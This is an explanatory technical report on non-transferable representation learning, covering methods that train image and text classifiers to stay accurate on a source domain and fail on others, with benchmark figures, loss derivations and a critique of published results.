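# Non-transferable representation learning: training models that work only on their intended domain

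## What does it mean for a model not to transfer?

Non-transferable learning trains a machine-learning model to stay accurate on the data its makers intend and to fail on other data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". CIFAR10 and STL10 are two public collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model in the ordinary way on 8,000 CIFAR10 pictures. It correctly labelled 86.6% of unseen CIFAR10 pictures and 67.6% of STL10 pictures, which it had not been trained on. The same network, trained with the first non-transferable method, still scored 86.5% on CIFAR10 but only 9.9% on STL10, about the 10% expected from blind guessing among ten labels. The paper's own method,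 H-NTL, did about as well, with 87.6% and 9.6%.

Those figures come from pictures resized to 64 by 64 pixels. At 32 by 32, the ordinary model scored 61.6% on STL10, the first method lowered that only to 49.6%, and H-NTL lowered it to 28.1%. The resizing may explain part of the difference, because a model can fail selectively only on data that it can distinguish from the data it should serve. CIFAR10 pictures are originally 32 pixels wide and STL10 pictures 96, according to *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019). Resizing to 64 therefore stretches and blurs the CIFAR10 pictures while it shrinks the STL10 ones, which gives the network an easy cue for telling the collections apart. At 32 pixels, much of that cue disappears.

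### Domains, representations and ordinary transfer

Researchers call each such collection a domain, a kind of data with its own statistical distribution. Photographs and clip art of the same objects are two domains. The model should work on the source domain (CIFAR10 above) and fail on a target domain (STL10). Source accuracy and target accuracy are the shares of correct predictions on each. A successful method keeps source accuracy high and makes target accuracy low.

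The network has two parts. The feature extractor, the larger part by far, turns a picture into a vector of numbers called the picture's representation. The classifier, a few layers on top, turns that vector into a label. (The field also uses "classifier" for the whole program.) *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the idea of training models not to transfer, used a standard network called VGG-13 as the feature extractor for CIFAR10 and STL10, with three further layers as the classifier.

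It matters which part of the model fails. If only the classifier goes wrong on target pictures, and their representations still separate dogs from trucks, a few labelled target pictures are enough to repair the model by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of data), as Wang and colleagues point out. This is why researchers speak of non-transferable representations, and why the field's first method was designed to change the vectors as well as the labels.

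An ordinary model can transfer even though its training doesn't involve the target domain. The simplest explanation is that the two domains share the features that identify a class, so a feature extractor that learns to detect a dog's muzzle and ears in one collection can also detect them in the other. In the experiments above, the network also had a head start because it began from weights trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs.

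Models can transfer without that head start. French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, trained networks from random weights and found that one trained on CIFAR10 scored 72.8% on STL10, while one trained on STL10 itself scored 67.8%. They attributed this to the small size of the STL10 training set, which has 5,000 pictures against 50,000 in CIFAR10. The network trained on STL10 scored only 51.9% on CIFAR10, against 88.9% for one trained on CIFAR10. For anyone with only a few thousand labelled pictures, somebody else's model can therefore be better than their own, which is what worries the owner of a valuable model.

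*Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) defines transfer more formally. A source domain transfers to a target domain if every model that is close to the best possible on the source is also close to the best possible on the target, so a single exception means that transfer fails. When two models do equally well on the source data, that data alone can't tell us which to choose, and one of them may do badly elsewhere. This is a problem for people who want transfer, but non-transferable learning depends on it, because the training amounts to searching among models with good source accuracy for one with bad target accuracy.

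### The objective and the two settings

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey of the field, treat the existing methods as variants of one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\big[L_{\text{src}}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[L_{\text{tgt}}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here f is the network, θ its adjustable weights, x a picture, y its correct label, and S and T the source and target domains. The two L's are losses, which grow as the prediction departs from the correct label, and 𝔼 is an average over a domain. The source term is the ordinary training loss. The target term is subtracted, so error on the target domain lowers the total, and λ sets how much that error counts relative to source accuracy. When λ is zero, the objective reduces to ordinary training.

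The usual losses have no upper limit, so a network can keep becoming more confidently wrong on the target domain until the formula's target term outweighs its source term. The original method therefore caps the target term, and also pushes the two domains' representations apart. Several later methods give the network something definite to learn on target pictures instead of maximising a loss. One uses the correct label shifted by one place. H-NTL uses the picture's style, roughly everything about it that does not determine its class. According to Hong, Xiang and Liu, training converges more reliably with a definite goal.

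The formula also doesn't specify how low target accuracy should be. Target accuracy should be compared with chance, which is what predictions that carry no information about the label score on average. An accuracy of zero would be a weakness, because with two classes, anyone could make the model perfect by swapping the labels. Similarly, if a network had learned shifted labels perfectly, an attacker could recover the correct ones by shifting them back.

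Methods differ in what data the trainer has. In the target-specified setting, the trainer has target data, usually with labels, and can compute the target term directly. In the source-only setting, the trainer has only source data and wants the model to fail on every other domain. Published methods for this setting use the source data to make a substitute for the missing target data. Wang and colleagues train a generative network to produce altered versions of the source pictures, while Hong and colleagues blur, sharpen and otherwise distort the pictures directly.

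Preventing transfer can be much harder without training data from the target domain. With CIFAR10 as the source and STL10 as the target, both at 64 pixels, the original method reduced STL10 accuracy to 9.9% when it trained on STL10 images, but only to 47.2% when it didn't. H-NTL did almost as well without them, reducing accuracy to 9.8%.

Hong, Shen and Liu (2024) found in *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile* that even when the trainer specifies a target domain, accuracy also drops widely on third-party domains, which have the same classes but are neither the source nor the target used in training. This suits an owner who wants to tie a model to a single domain, but not one who wants to block one use and leave the rest alone.

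### The reverse of domain adaptation

Most research on transfer tries to improve a model's accuracy on new domains, which is the opposite of non-transferable learning's aim. Domain adaptation uses a labelled source and some target data, often unlabelled, to try to raise accuracy on that target. Domain generalisation tries to do the same without seeing the target during training. Target-specified non-transferable learning reverses domain adaptation, and the source-only setting reverses domain generalisation from a single source.

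Domain adaptation and non-transferable learning share tools. Many adaptation methods shrink the statistical distance between the representations of two domains, while the original non-transferable method enlarges it. Hong, Xiang and Liu note that techniques for adapting a model to a new domain can also be used to attack a model whose owner has tried to prevent that adaptation.

### Who wants a model that fails

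Wang and colleagues wanted to protect model owners from theft. A good model takes careful design, a lot of high-quality data, long training on professional hardware and expert tuning. A thief who copies the finished weights gets the model without paying for any of this. The copy is worth less to the thief if it works only on the owner's kind of data.

An owner may also want to limit what legitimate users do. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants to prevent its use on teenagers, though their experiments are all on image classification. Unlike in the case of theft, the restriction here depends on the data, regardless of who runs the model.

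Hong, Xiang and Liu's first concern is misuse. A model that generalises well may also generalise to harmful material, so they suggest treating such material as the target domain. This could, for instance, stop customers of a fine-tuning service from retraining a language model to answer dangerous requests. That task is very different from classifying photographs of animals, so success on STL10 is weak evidence that the approach would work for it.

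Other techniques serve some of these purposes by different means. An owner can encrypt a model's weights with an access key to control who can run the model, but anyone who has the key, legitimately or not, can run it on any data. Watermarking adds a hidden pattern or behaviour that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy, but the copy remains fully usable. Non-transferable training can also serve as a watermark if the model fails on pictures that contain a secret patch. Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples, whereas non-transferable learning restricts a model on a kind of data that its ordinary training may never have included.

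### The datasets and their chance levels

The setting usually assumes that both domains have the same classes. For example, CIFAR10 and STL10 both contain dogs, and the model should recognise dogs in one but not the other. Of the eleven works that Hong, Xiang and Liu tabulate, only ArchLock and SOPHON allow the classes to differ. Low target accuracy therefore means that the model fails at the same task on different-looking data. It gives little information about whether a thief could keep the feature extractor and replace the classifier with one trained to recognise something else.

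Most of the evidence comes from a few image collections. The digit sets are five datasets of the numerals 0 to 9: MNIST (handwritten), USPS (scanned from envelopes by the US Postal Service), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on varied backgrounds) and SYN-D (synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds). VisDA pairs renderings of 3D models with real images. Office-Home covers everyday objects in four domains, including clip art and product photographs without backgrounds. DomainNet is the largest collection, with six domains.

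The table gives the number of classes in each and the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by that number. The last column gives the averages that Hong, Xiang and Liu measured for ordinary training across pairs of domains, using 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Collection | Domains | Classes | Chance level | Ordinary training: source / target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sets | 5 | 10 | 10% | 97.7% / 56.0% |
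| CIFAR10 and STL10 | 2 | 10 each, 9 shared | 10% or 11% | 88.2% / 65.7% |
| VisDA | 2 | 12 | 8.3% | 86.8% / 37.7% |
| Office-Home | 4 | 65 | 1.5% | 66.4% / 36.9% |
| DomainNet | 6 | 345 | 0.3% | 45.6% / 9.9% |

The entry for CIFAR10 and STL10 is uncertain because their classes don't fully match. CIFAR10 has a frog class and STL10 has a monkey class, and neither has a counterpart in the other dataset. French and colleagues dropped both, which leaves nine classes and a chance level of 11%. Wang and colleagues say they follow that procedure, but they describe both datasets as having ten classes. A test on 1,000 pictures has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the results can't show which number of classes they used, and 9.9% is effectively chance in either case.

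Transfer also varies widely between pairs of domains, which an average doesn't show. Among the digit sets, Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary model trained on USPS scored 26.8% on SVHN, while one trained on MNIST-M scored 97.0% on MNIST, higher than its 91.3% on MNIST-M. MNIST's plain digits are easier to read than the same digits on MNIST-M's busy backgrounds. A method therefore has far more transfer to remove for some pairs than for others.

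A target accuracy near 10% also means different things in different rows. On STL10, it is about chance, so the model can no longer do the task. On Office-Home, H-NTL lowered accuracy on clip art from 31.6% to 6.7% in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, which is still more than four times chance. On DomainNet, an ordinary model with no restriction already averages 9.9% on the target, the same figure as in the opening example and about thirty times chance.

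## How did the first methods stop a model from transferring?

Wang and colleagues derived the original method by inverting the information bottleneck, a theory from 2000 of what makes a representation good. The theory is based on mutual information, I(*a*;*b*), which is the number of bits by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. It is zero when the two are independent. With ten equally common classes, a representation that reveals the class exactly carries log₂10, or 3.32 bits, of information about the label.

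### Reversing the information bottleneck

Here x is the picture, y is its label, z is the representation, and n is a nuisance, meaning anything other than the label that affects the picture, such as the lighting or the camera. In the version of the theory that Wang and colleagues use, an ideal representation keeps all the picture's information about the label (I(z;y) = I(x;y)) and as little other information about the picture as possible (a small I(z;x)). It also contains no information about the nuisance (I(z;n) = 0), a property called invariance.

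The nuisance n can also be the domain, with n = 0 for a source picture and n = 1 for a target picture. An invariant representation carries no information about which domain a picture came from, so a classifier that works on one domain has a good chance of working on the other. Non-transferable learning instead needs a large I(z;n). If the two domains are equally common, I(z;n) is at most one bit, which it reaches when the representation reveals the domain with certainty.

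It is hard to compute I(z;n) during training, so Wang and colleagues looked for related quantities that they could control. Their Proposition 1 is:

$$I(z;x)-I(z;y\mid n)\;\ge\;I(z;n)$$

The middle term, I(z;y|n), is the information z carries about the label once the domain is known. The proof starts from the fact that a network computes z from the picture alone, so z can't carry more information about the pair (y, n) than about the picture, which means I(z;x) ≥ I(z;y,n). The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into I(z;n) + I(z;y|n), and subtracting I(z;y|n) from both sides gives the proposition.

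This suggests reducing I(z;y|n) and leaving I(z;x) alone, since shrinking I(z;x) would lower the left-hand side. The reduction must come only from target pictures, because the model must still classify source pictures. Suppose an ordinary model recognises ten classes perfectly in both domains, so that I(z;y|n) is 3.32 bits. Removing all label information from the target half lowers the average across the two domains to 1.66 bits, which raises the left-hand side by 1.66 bits if I(z;x) stays the same.

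But the left-hand side is only an upper bound on I(z;n), so increasing it allows the representation to depend more on the domain but does not guarantee that it will.

### Why raising target error is not enough

The simplest loss that follows from this reasoning is:

$$L = L_S-\min(\beta,\;\alpha\,L_A)$$

L_S is the average loss on the source pictures, and L_A is the average loss on the target pictures in the training set. When a picture has a single correct label, its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that label. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Wang and colleagues set the scaling factor α to 0.1 and the cap β to 1.0, so the target term stops growing when L_A reaches 10. If every target picture had a loss of 10, p would be about 0.00005 for each.

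A theorem in the same paper states that a higher L_A means the representation contains less information about the label. Its proof assumes that the representation holds no information about the label beyond what is in the final prediction, which can be false even when target error is high. For example, the feature extractor might put dogs in one region and trucks in another for both domains, with one coordinate of the vector differing slightly between CIFAR10 and STL10. The classifier can learn to return wrong labels whenever that coordinate indicates STL10. Target error then rises sharply while the representations hardly change, so the model is easy to repair.

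The theorem also overlooks consistent errors, such as shifted labels, which produce an enormous loss and still identify the correct label.

To change more than the classifier, Wang and colleagues added a term that acts on the representations directly.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The added term uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of points are. It compares the similarity of points within each set with their similarity across the two sets:

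$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim S}\big[k(z,z')\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim S,\,z'\sim T}\big[k(z,z')\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim T}\big[k(z,z')\big],\qquad k(z,z')=e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}$$

The function k, called a Gaussian kernel, is a similarity score. It equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart.

In the simplest case, every source picture is at one point and every target picture is at another, a distance d away. Then both within-domain averages are 1, the average across domains is e^(−d²), and the MMD is 2 − 2e^(−d²).

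| Distance d | Similarity across domains | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 2.00 |

Nearly all of the increase comes before d = 2. After that, pushing the domains further apart gains almost nothing.

In practice, source pictures can't collapse to one point, because the classifier has to tell their classes apart. Suppose they form ten tight clusters of equal size, one per class, far from one another. Two random source pictures share a cluster one time in ten, so the first term falls from 1 to 0.1. If the target pictures also keep ten separate clusters, the MMD is at most 0.2, however far they are from the source clusters. If they collapse into a single distant cluster, the MMD is 1.1. Maximising MMD can therefore also favour representations that lump the target classes together, which makes the model harder to repair.

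These numbers illustrate the formula, not the values in a real run, because the experiments used five kernels whose widths scale with the distances between samples. Wang and colleagues prove that I(z;n) rises with MMD if the domains have equal numbers of samples and each domain's samples are spread symmetrically around their centre. They also checked this on MNIST by training separate networks in every round to guess the domain from the representation. The resulting estimate of I(z;n) rose over the whole run.

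### The complete loss

The original method multiplies the two ingredients:

$$L = L_S-\min(\beta,\;\alpha\,L_A\,L_{dis}),\qquad L_{dis}=\min(\beta',\;\alpha'\,\text{MMD})$$

The target term multiplies the error on the target domain, L_A, by the distance between the two domains' representations, L_dis. If the representations are identical, L_dis is zero and the term disappears, no matter how wrong the predictions are. This discourages changes to the classifier alone but doesn't rule them out. A network that starts from ImageNet weights will usually place the two domains some distance apart already, so raising L_A alone still lowers the total loss.

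The outer cap β keeps the target term from overwhelming source accuracy. The inner cap β′ is meant to stop the MMD from dominating in the same way, but it has no effect at the published settings. The kernel in the formula can't give an MMD above 2, and α′ is 0.1, so the scaled value is at most 0.2, while β′ is 1.0. Even if the code sums all five kernels, the scaled value can't exceed 1.0. In practice, the levelling-off shown in the table above limits the distance term.

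The method isn't very sensitive to α, at least on easy data. Wang and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.50 with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target. Source accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.6%, and target accuracy between 14.2% and 14.5%. With STL10 as the source and CIFAR10 as the target, source accuracy fell from 88.0% at the lowest α to 83.0% at the highest, while target accuracy stayed near chance.

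### Making stand-ins for an unknown target

The source-only setting has no target data to put into this loss, so Wang and colleagues generate a substitute with a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of networks in which a generator produces pictures and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator receives random noise and a label, such as "7". The discriminator has one output for real or fake and another for the class. After this stage, the generator produces pictures that resemble the source and show the requested digit.

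The generator then trains further, with the discriminator fixed, to increase the MMD between the discriminator's representations of real and generated pictures, up to a set limit. A second term in the loss ensures that the discriminator still classifies a generated 7 as a 7. Without this term, the pictures could become meaningless noise, and training the model to fail on noise would not stop a thief from using it on real digits.

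Five limits, from 0.1 to 0.5, give stand-ins at five distances from the source. In the two-point example, these limits correspond to gaps between 0.23 and 0.54. The stand-ins are deliberately kept close to the source because an ordinary model is most likely to transfer to nearby domains.

Training follows the steepest increase in MMD, so the five sets might all differ from the source in the same way. To vary them, Wang and colleagues copy the trained pair of networks several times and freeze a different share of the generator in each copy, so the change must come from the remaining layers. Four such directions at five distances give twenty sets of stand-ins, which replace target data in the loss.

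### Early results and later retests

The digit experiments, published in 2022, used 8,000 training and 1,000 test pictures from each domain. Each of the five digit sets served in turn as the source, with the other four as targets. The table gives source accuracy and the average fall in target accuracy, relative to ordinary training.

| Source | Source accuracy: ordinary / target-specified | Relative fall elsewhere: target-specified | Relative fall elsewhere: source-only |
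|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% / 97.9% | 78% | 72% |
| USPS | 99.8% / 98.8% | 80% | 83% |
| SVHN | 89.5% / 88.4% | 78% | 79% |
| MNIST-M | 91.3% / 89.2% | 80% | 81% |
| SYN-D | 97.2% / 96.1% | 82% | 61% |

The target-specified version reduced source accuracy by 1% to 2.3% in relative terms. On the targets, the relative drop depended on how well the model had transferred before. For a model trained on MNIST-M, accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.0% to 11.7%, a relative drop of 88%. For a model trained on MNIST, accuracy on SVHN fell from 33.3% to 13.1%, a relative drop of only 61%, but it ended about as close to chance. The source-only version sometimes left target accuracy further above chance. A model trained on SYN-D still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly.

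Later groups had less success with the source-only version. In *Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization*, Wang, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran the original implementation on pairs of domains where an ordinary model scores above 80%. From MNIST to USPS, it lowered accuracy from 86.2% to only 71.1%, whereas the 2022 paper reported a final accuracy of 13.8%. From USPS to MNIST, the final accuracy was 72.9% in the retest and 6.7% in the original. The method did work on one pair, MNIST-M to USPS, where accuracy fell to 13.4%. The set-ups clearly differed, since the ordinary model scored 85.6% from SYN-D to SVHN in the retest but only 37.8% in the 2022 paper. This makes the cause of the weaker results hard to identify, but the 2022 source-only figures evidently depend on details of the set-up.

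The target-specified version has proved more reliable, with exceptions. *Authorize-on-Demand* (2026) tested it with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, on Office-31, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object shown in Amazon product pictures, digital SLR photographs and webcam photographs. With the SLR photographs as the source domain, accuracy on the webcam photographs fell from 98.8% to 8.8%. With the webcam photographs as the source, accuracy on the SLR photographs fell only from 92.5% to 91.3%. The two domains look much alike, which makes them hard for the network to separate, but their similarity can't fully explain the second result because the method worked well in the first case.

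### Text, without target labels

The original loss needs a label for every target picture, because L_A measures error against that label. *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (Zeng and Lu, 2022) removed this requirement with a method called UNTL. Instead of raising target error directly, UNTL adds two terms to the ordinary source loss that separate the source and target representations. One is a capped MMD, and the other comes from a domain classifier, a small extra network that predicts from the representation whether a text belongs to the source or the target. The feature extractor is trained to make that prediction easy. A well-known domain adaptation method also uses a domain classifier, but trains the extractor to make the prediction fail.

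Zeng and Lu tested UNTL on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. The domains are five genres: articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. The feature extractor was BERT, a language model from 2018. Ordinary models trained on one genre scored between 71.6% and 80.4% on the others, while models trained with UNTL scored between 32.6% and 40.0%. UNTL lowered accuracy on the source genre by about one percentage point on average, and by 2.3 points for *Slate*. The original method, which uses the target labels, did about equally well.

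The full method averaged 77.4% accuracy on the source domain and 35.3% on the target. Removing MMD raised target accuracy to 43.1%. Removing the domain classifier barely changed target accuracy, at 35.5%, but lowered source accuracy to 74.0%. Of the two, MMD does more to lower target accuracy, while the domain classifier mainly helps preserve source accuracy.

Zeng and Lu justify their approach with a classic bound from domain adaptation theory. Error on the target domain is at most the error on the source domain, plus half a measure of the divergence between the domains, plus a constant. Their training increases the divergence, which raises the bound. As with Proposition 1, a higher bound allows target error to increase but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

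Zeng and Lu observed that the trained model tends to give every target text the same label, which would explain how accuracy falls to chance even though the loss has no term for target errors. This fits the cluster example above, in which MMD is larger when all target points lie together. The original digit results may show the same behaviour. USPS accuracy stayed at about 14% whatever the value of α, and a model could score this by giving every picture the same label, because the digits in the set are not equally common. A constant label contains no information about the true class, but its accuracy depends on the mix of classes. Zeng and Lu warn that accuracy would look high if nearly all target texts happened to have the label the model usually gives.

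Two other versions keep the model's ability on the target domain but require a secret key to use it, so that paying members can use the model on everything and other users cannot. In one version, the key is a fixed, deliberately ungrammatical sentence at the start of the input. In the other, it is an adapter, a small module of 99,000 weights that transforms the input before BERT processes it. Training moves the representations of target texts towards those of source texts when the key is present, and away from them when it is absent. The sentence raised average target accuracy from 36.0% to 69.7% and the adapter raised it from 36.1% to 74.4%, compared with about 75% for ordinary training. Adding the sentence to source texts lowered accuracy on them by about five points, while the adapter did not lower it.

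### Mixed-style pictures as a barrier

CUTI-domain (2023) and its successor CUPI-domain (2024) again use labelled pictures and raise target error, but they add harder examples. According to *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024), CUTI-domain constructs a middle domain that combines the style of the source with the content of the target. For example, an STL10 picture of a dog would take on the colours and texture of a CIFAR10 picture. CUTI-domain trains the model to fail on both the middle domain and the target.

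The middle domain lies between the source and the target, so making the model fail there should confine it more tightly to the source. Restyling a target picture to resemble the source more closely would then not be enough to get a correct answer. But the more closely a middle picture resembles a source picture, the harder it is for the model to fail on the middle picture and succeed on the source picture. CUPI-domain mixes features from several layers of the network and stores typical features of each class in a memory, which makes the mixing more stable.

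Both methods also have a source-only version, which uses adaptive instance normalisation to change a picture's style by replacing the mean and spread of each of its feature channels. Hong, Xiang and Liu report that the two methods add random noise to this step to produce pictures in random styles, and train on these pictures together with the stand-ins from the original generator.

### Deliberately wrong labels

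Wang, Chi and colleagues replaced the error term with a specific wrong label. Their source-only method, Domain Specified Optimization (DSO), trains the network to predict the correct label plus one, with the last class wrapping round to the first. Deciding which pictures should get the wrong labels is difficult because there are no target pictures and the source pictures need the correct labels.

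The solution comes from robust statistics. Among all distributions within a certain divergence of the source, the method trains against the worst one, where the model's predictions are furthest from the wrong labels. In practice, each such distribution is a reweighting of the source pictures in a training batch. A scaling factor shrinks the wrong-label term towards zero when the worst distribution is nearly identical to the source, which limits the conflict with ordinary training.

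Reweighting adds no new pictures, so if the source contains only photographs, every reweighted version does too, and none of them resembles clip art. Wang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of distance would allow distributions with different pictures, but they reject it because it requires too much computation. They argue that distant domains matter less, since an ordinary model already does badly there.

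In tests, DSO reduced transfer more than the original generator did, but often not by much in absolute terms. A source-target pair counted as a success if target accuracy fell below 70%, and DSO succeeded on 15 of 16 pairs, compared with 4 for the generator. But its success from MNIST to USPS left target accuracy at 68.5%, where chance is about 10%, so a thief would still have a usable model.

The results are much stronger when unlabelled target pictures are available. The variant TDSO takes the model's prediction for each target picture, shifts it by one class, and trains the model on the shifted label. With Office-31's SLR photographs as the source and its webcam photographs as the target, TDSO lowered target accuracy to 36.9% using a fifth of the target pictures and to 4.8% using all of them, where chance is 3.2%. Source accuracy was 98.2% when it used all of them.

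Shifting the labels by one is easy to undo, so Wang, Chi and colleagues also tried random wrong labels, which they describe as irreversible. These worked about as well on two collections. Random wrong labels may also leak information, though. If each wrong class appears equally often as the label for a kind of picture, a well-trained model gives the correct class the lowest probability, and an attacker who sees the probabilities could pick the least likely class.

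### Pruning a finished model

The methods so far all train with source data. Peng and colleagues consider an owner who has only a trained model, perhaps because the source data belongs to somebody else. Their method, MAP (for "mask pruning"), learns which weights to delete and leaves the rest unchanged. It relies on the hypothesis that a trained network contains a smaller one that is equally accurate on the source but much worse on the target. The deleted weights would then be responsible for the transfer.

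To protect source accuracy, MAP needs pictures that resemble the source data. One generator produces new pictures that the original model classifies confidently, and another reproduces the features of earlier ones to keep them in the training. The pruned model learns to match the original model's predictions on these pictures. On unlabelled target pictures, training raises the pruned model's error, using the original model's prediction as the correct label. If that prediction is not confident, MAP averages the predictions for several altered copies of the picture.

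These substitute labels are a weak point. The ordinary model at the start of this report mislabelled about a third of STL10 pictures, and moving away from those wrong predictions could make some of the new answers correct.

MAP also has a version for owners with neither source nor target data. Another generator changes the style of the synthetic source pictures, and two terms in its loss control the change. One reduces the mutual information between the representations of the old and new pictures. The other keeps the MMD within each class small to preserve the pictures' content, which is the reverse of MMD's role in the original method.

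### Maximising error or fitting a wrong answer

These methods differ most in what training aims for on target data:

| Method | Data in training | Aim on target data |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | Source and target, both labelled | Maximise error and distance between representations |
| UNTL | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Maximise distance and make the domain easy to predict |
| CUTI-domain, CUPI-domain | Source and target, both labelled | Maximise error, also on mixed-style pictures |
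| DSO | Labelled source only | Fit wrong labels on reweighted source pictures |
| TDSO | Labelled source, unlabelled target | Fit the model's own prediction plus one |
| MAP | Finished model, with or without unlabelled target | Maximise error against the original model's prediction |

Fitting a definite answer converges better than maximising error because of the gradients, which determine how strongly each training step changes the model. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. When training maximises −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label, it lowers that label's score with a gradient of size 1 − p. As the model gets worse, p approaches zero and the gradient grows towards its maximum size of 1. The score has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely.

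When training instead fits a chosen wrong label, the gradient that raises that label's score has size 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives the label. This gradient shrinks as the model learns, reaching 0.001 once q is 99.9%. Under error maximisation, a model at the equivalent point, with a probability of 0.1% for the correct label, still has a gradient of 0.999. Because the same weights serve both domains, a gradient that stays large on target predictions keeps disturbing source predictions.

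A cap prevents the loss from diverging, but the target term has no influence above the cap and nearly full influence just below it. Training on the source can move the model back below the cap and restore that influence. MMD changes more smoothly because it levels off by itself.

The evidence that instability matters in practice is mixed. Wang, Chi and colleagues show that both parts of DSO's loss settle within 1,500 steps on one pair of Office-31 domains. But the original method, which maximises error under a cap, also trained successfully on digits over a fifty-fold range of α. Instability is probably a bigger concern on harder data, where the two aims conflict more over the same weights.

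If a model is trained to give a definite answer on target pictures, that answer also has to hide the class, which shifted labels don't do. Hong, Xiang and Liu describe two alternatives. SOPHON, which is designed to resist fine-tuning, can train the model to give every class the same probability on target pictures, so the output reveals nothing about the class. H-NTL's style target also hides the class if style is roughly independent of content, as the method assumes.

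## Why separate content from style?

H-NTL trains a network on the style of target pictures because Hong and colleagues think that earlier methods can weaken the wrong statistical links. The original method's loss, for example, does not distinguish an animal from the ground it stands on. Hong and colleagues describe a wildlife park that trains a classifier on pictures of its camels and sheep in the open. The park wants the classifier to fail on a zoo's pictures of the same two animals.

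### Desert means camel

In the park, camels mostly stand in desert and sheep on grassland. If 95% of each animal's pictures have the usual background, a network that classifies them by background alone would be 95% accurate.

Ordinary training can also produce this shortcut, but non-transferable training encourages it, because the objective favours features that predict the label in the park and fail in the zoo. If the zoo's enclosures all have concrete floors, the ground is such a feature, whereas a camel's hump identifies camels in both places.

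Hong and colleagues call this error *spurious correlation*. In the source domain, the model associates a style with a label, such as a desert background with "camel". It then works on most park pictures but fails on any camel standing on grass.

The matching mistake in the target domain is *fake independence*. The network can raise its error on zoo pictures by learning to treat a hump there as unrelated to the label. But the hump makes the label "camel" in the zoo as much as in the park, so the independence exists only in the model. Since one feature extractor serves both domains, learning to ignore the hump in the zoo may also make the network rely on it less in the park.

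The reason fake independence counts as an error is less obvious, because any model that fails on the zoo, including H-NTL's, gives labels there that are unrelated to the animal. The model that Hong and colleagues consider ideal differs in its representation of a zoo picture, which describes the zoo and leaves out the animal. With fake independence, the representation keeps the animal and the model attaches a useless label to it.

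The original loss also has a harmless solution. A network could recognise the animals properly and fail only when it detects, from the fences and concrete, that a picture comes from the zoo. It would still recognise a camel on grass. The argument therefore shows only that earlier methods can go wrong, so an experiment is needed to show that they do.

### A causal model of the pictures

Hong and colleagues describe how a labelled picture comes about with three equations:

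$$X=f_X(S,C,\varepsilon_X),\qquad D=f_D(S,\varepsilon_D),\qquad Y=f_Y(C,\varepsilon_Y)$$

X is the picture, Y its label, D its domain, C the content factor and S the style factor. The ε terms are independent noise. Content causes the label, style causes the domain, and both together cause the picture. A trainer can observe X, Y and D but has to infer C and S.

The model also links content (C) and style (S) through a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause. In the park, dry land accounts for both the sand and the camels. Desert predicts the label "camel" only through this link, because the model has no arrow from style to the label.

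A causal model specifies what would happen if the style S were changed and the content C stayed the same, an intervention written do(S). Moving a camel onto grass changes S but not C, so the correct label is still "camel". A network's prediction also stays the same if it relies on the content, but changes if it relies on the ground.

The arrow from style to domain is debatable. The domain causes the style if it is the place where a picture was taken, but the style determines the domain if the domain is defined by the presence of a watermark. Hong and colleagues accept both readings and built a version of H-NTL with the arrow reversed. At 64 pixels, its accuracy was 88.1% on the source, CIFAR10, and 11.8% on the target, STL10, close to the standard version's results. Because both versions perform similarly, accuracy is weak evidence for the causal model.

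### Optimal untransferability

The goal has a formal definition. Let N_s and N_t be the representations of source and target pictures. They have *optimal untransferability* if

$$N_t \perp\!\!\!\perp N_s \quad\text{and}\quad N_t \perp\!\!\!\perp Y,$$

where the symbol ⫫ means statistical independence: knowing one quantity gives no information about the other.

Requiring target representations to be independent of the label is a strong condition, because no classifier built on them can then do better than always guessing the most common class. This rules out models that only shift the labels and models in which only the classifier fails. It does not restrict what a thief could achieve by retraining the feature extractor.

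Independence from the source is harder to interpret. Two quantities are independent or dependent only under a joint distribution, which here means a rule for matching source pictures with target pictures. CIFAR10 and STL10 come with no such rule, and the definition doesn't supply one. The meaning of the condition changes with the rule:

- If we draw the two pictures separately at random, their representations are independent for every network, including an ordinary one. The condition is then empty.
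- If we draw two pictures of the same class and otherwise at random, the class is all that connects them. For a network whose source representation reveals the class, the condition then holds exactly when target representations are independent of the label, so it adds nothing.
- If we match a picture with an altered copy of itself, the two share pose, breed and background as well as class. The condition then excludes all of these from the target representation if the source representation contains them, which is stricter than excluding the class.

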